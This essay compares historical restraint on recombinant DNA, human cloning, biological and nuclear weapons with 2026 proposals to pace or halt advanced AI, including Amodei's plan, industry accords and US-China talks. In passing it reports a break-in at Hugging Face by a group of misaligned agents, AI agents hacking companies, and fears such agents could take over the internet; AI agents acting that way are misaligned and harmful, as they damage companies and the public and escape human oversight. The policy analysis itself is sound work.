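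Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, drew on the same history in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Some people who fear that somebody will build a machine that destroys humanity want to build a safer one first. Grace replied that they should at least consider preventing such machines altogether. Her examples of restraint include human cloning and early genetic engineering, and her research group, AI Impacts, has studied others as "resisted technological temptations". A case counts as evidence against inevitability only if the technology was tempting, so the strength of that evidence depends on what people gave up.

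### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The letter had no legal force, but researchers generally complied.

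In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions that matched its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would continue to put off the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw grants from institutions that broke them. It relaxed the rules over the following years, as the feared epidemics did not appear.

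The pause held, but it lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop before anyone gets hurt, even when they expect great benefits from going on, but it is not an example of people permanently refusing a profitable technology. The pause also depended on a small profession whose members mostly knew one another and relied on public money.

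### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts. Within weeks, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, partly because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning.

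In 2002 a company linked to a religious movement announced a cloned baby but offered no proof, and nobody has since shown that a cloned person exists. Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so primate biology does not rule out cloning. Restraint on human cloning has therefore lasted almost 30 years without a worldwide treaty.

However, cloning was never very tempting. Most people who want children have other ways to have them, and a doctor who tried cloning would risk going to prison and producing a badly deformed baby. One person can also break a norm like this. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and other scientists did not rush to copy him. A single violation was tolerable for gene editing, but a ban on superintelligence might have to prevent even one.

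### Biological weapons

The United States developed biological weapons from the Second World War until 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced them. His advisers saw little military use for weapons that act slowly and spread unpredictably, especially since the country had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no inspectors.

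The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Its scientists also made bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the kind of experiment that Berg's letter had asked researchers to postpone. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

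The ban on biological weapons failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme, though most countries have apparently kept to it and no army has openly used germs in war since 1945. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and also reassured him about the Americans. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put company secrets at risk.

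### Nuclear weapons

Nobody who could build the first atomic bomb refused to. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. The United States started its project partly because it feared Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but it continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

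Restraint came later and was partial. A 1963 treaty stopped most testing in the open air. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear materials. Sanctions deterred some governments, and American promises of protection gave others less reason to want a bomb. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

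These limits are incomplete. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the 1968 treaty, North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Still, the limits show that rivals can restrict a weapon they both want, though these rivals did so only after seeing what it did to Hiroshima.

### How AI compares

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Human cloning | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
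|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Little at first | None | Doubtful for countries with nuclear weapons | Very high | Very high |
| Profit | High, but years away | Low | None | None from the bombs themselves | Very high already |
| Cost of entry | An ordinary laboratory | A clinic and rare skills | A modest laboratory | Reactors or enrichment plants | Billions of dollars to train a leading model, little to copy one |
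| Ease of verification | Hard, but there were few laboratories | Easy once a child exists | Very hard | Fairly easy for large plants and tests | Easy for large data centres, hard for the programs they run |
| Visibility of harm | Hypothetical | Clear from cloned animals | Familiar from natural epidemics | Clear after Hiroshima | Clear for small incidents, hypothetical for extinction |

AI differs from these successes mainly in how much people would have to give up. Biologists paused for seven months, and Nixon gave up a weapon he thought he did not need. AI could bring military power comparable to that of nuclear weapons, along with profits that nobody expected from cloning or germ warfare. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called this "the trap", writing that the prize is so great that humanity finds it very hard to restrain AI at all (quoted in Axios' *Behind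 the Curtain*, 2026). Once it exists, AI is also harder to contain than plutonium, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

Training a leading AI model still takes an enormous number of specialised chips. A few companies design the best ones, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. If 100,000 chips each draw a kilowatt, they need 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. A data centre of that size is hard to hide from satellites or its power supplier. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons, which require large plants and rare materials, than biological weapons, which the Soviet agency Biopreparat could develop in buildings that looked like drug factories.

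Inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can tell what it is doing. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to records of the work or to devices that monitor the chips. Training may also come to require fewer chips. If researchers halved the computing power needed to train a given model every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, few enough to fit in a small office. Monitoring could therefore restrain developers for years, but a permanent ban would need tighter limits as methods improved.

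### Calls to slow down or stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*, more than 850 public figures signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Unlike the six-month pause that the institute proposed in 2023, the ban would have no fixed end date, but developers could still build less capable AI. The statement includes no method for inspectors to recognise a superintelligence before it is finished.

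The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked only for the means to slow all frontier AI developers later. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis (The Decoder).

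Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI during 2026. In January, his *The Adolescence of Technology* described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), he then thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was calling for companies to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. It gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

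His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Banks already have supervisors who work alongside their staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
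3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others. The later steps matter more for controlling the speed of development, because an evaluator can report that a company is moving too fast but cannot make its rivals slow down. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, whereas a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little because models were too weak.

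Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But he objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. Outsiders therefore have reason to check Amodei's proposals carefully, though Anthropic's lead does not make the proposals wrong.

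### What governments and companies have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that both governments published almost the same wording. They scheduled the next exchange for November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither measure limits the AI that either country builds.

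Four days after the visit, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The pact mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

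Trump and Xi met again in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale, at least had a written text that other countries could hold the Soviets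 to.

### What they have carried out

Anthropic has put some restraint into practice. By November, it had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also proposed laws that would require audits and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. No legislature has yet imposed such a speed limit on every company.

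The US government opposes global rules but has already restricted access to powerful models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These cases show that governments can stop a profitable AI product. However, the controls affected who could use finished models, and the companies could keep training new ones.

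Other governments have passed binding rules. The European Union's AI Act has placed legal duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025. In the United States, legislators behind three state laws on the safety of leading AI models defended the need for such laws in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), calling recent cases of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot". These laws deal mainly with how developers assess and report risks, and none limits how capable a model can be.

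### Whether a halt is feasible

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns whether a halt could work, and the other two would still count against a halt even if every country were willing to join. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

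His own change of mind is a reason to be careful with such judgments. In eight months, he went from thinking a slowdown impossible to proposing one. China remained a rival and AI became more profitable during that time, but his view of the danger changed. In the race models, too, a country that expects a worse catastrophe has more reason to keep a moratorium it trusts.

That trust would have to come from verification, and inspectors are more likely to find a secret project the longer it takes. If they had a 30% chance each year of discovering one, they would catch about 66% of three-year projects but only 30% of one-year projects. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological programme for about 15 years, but it faced no inspections and did not need buildings that used as much electricity as a city. A halt would be easier to enforce if it began while leading models still needed huge data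 centres than if it began after researchers had learned to train them with much less computing power.

China and the United States would both have to accept inspections, but their current policies make that less likely. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new American curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit. Such curbs show that governments can control the supply of chips, but they also give China a strong reason to make its own. If it succeeds, no outside government could enforce a halt by cutting off its chips.

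Negotiations may also take too long. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first atomic bomb, while Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months. Governments can move faster after a fright. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a nuclear test ban since the 1950s, and they signed one ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty banned the tests that each side could detect from a distance but not underground ones, because the three countries could not agree on inspections. A first agreement on AI could limit the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect, while negotiators worked on the rest.
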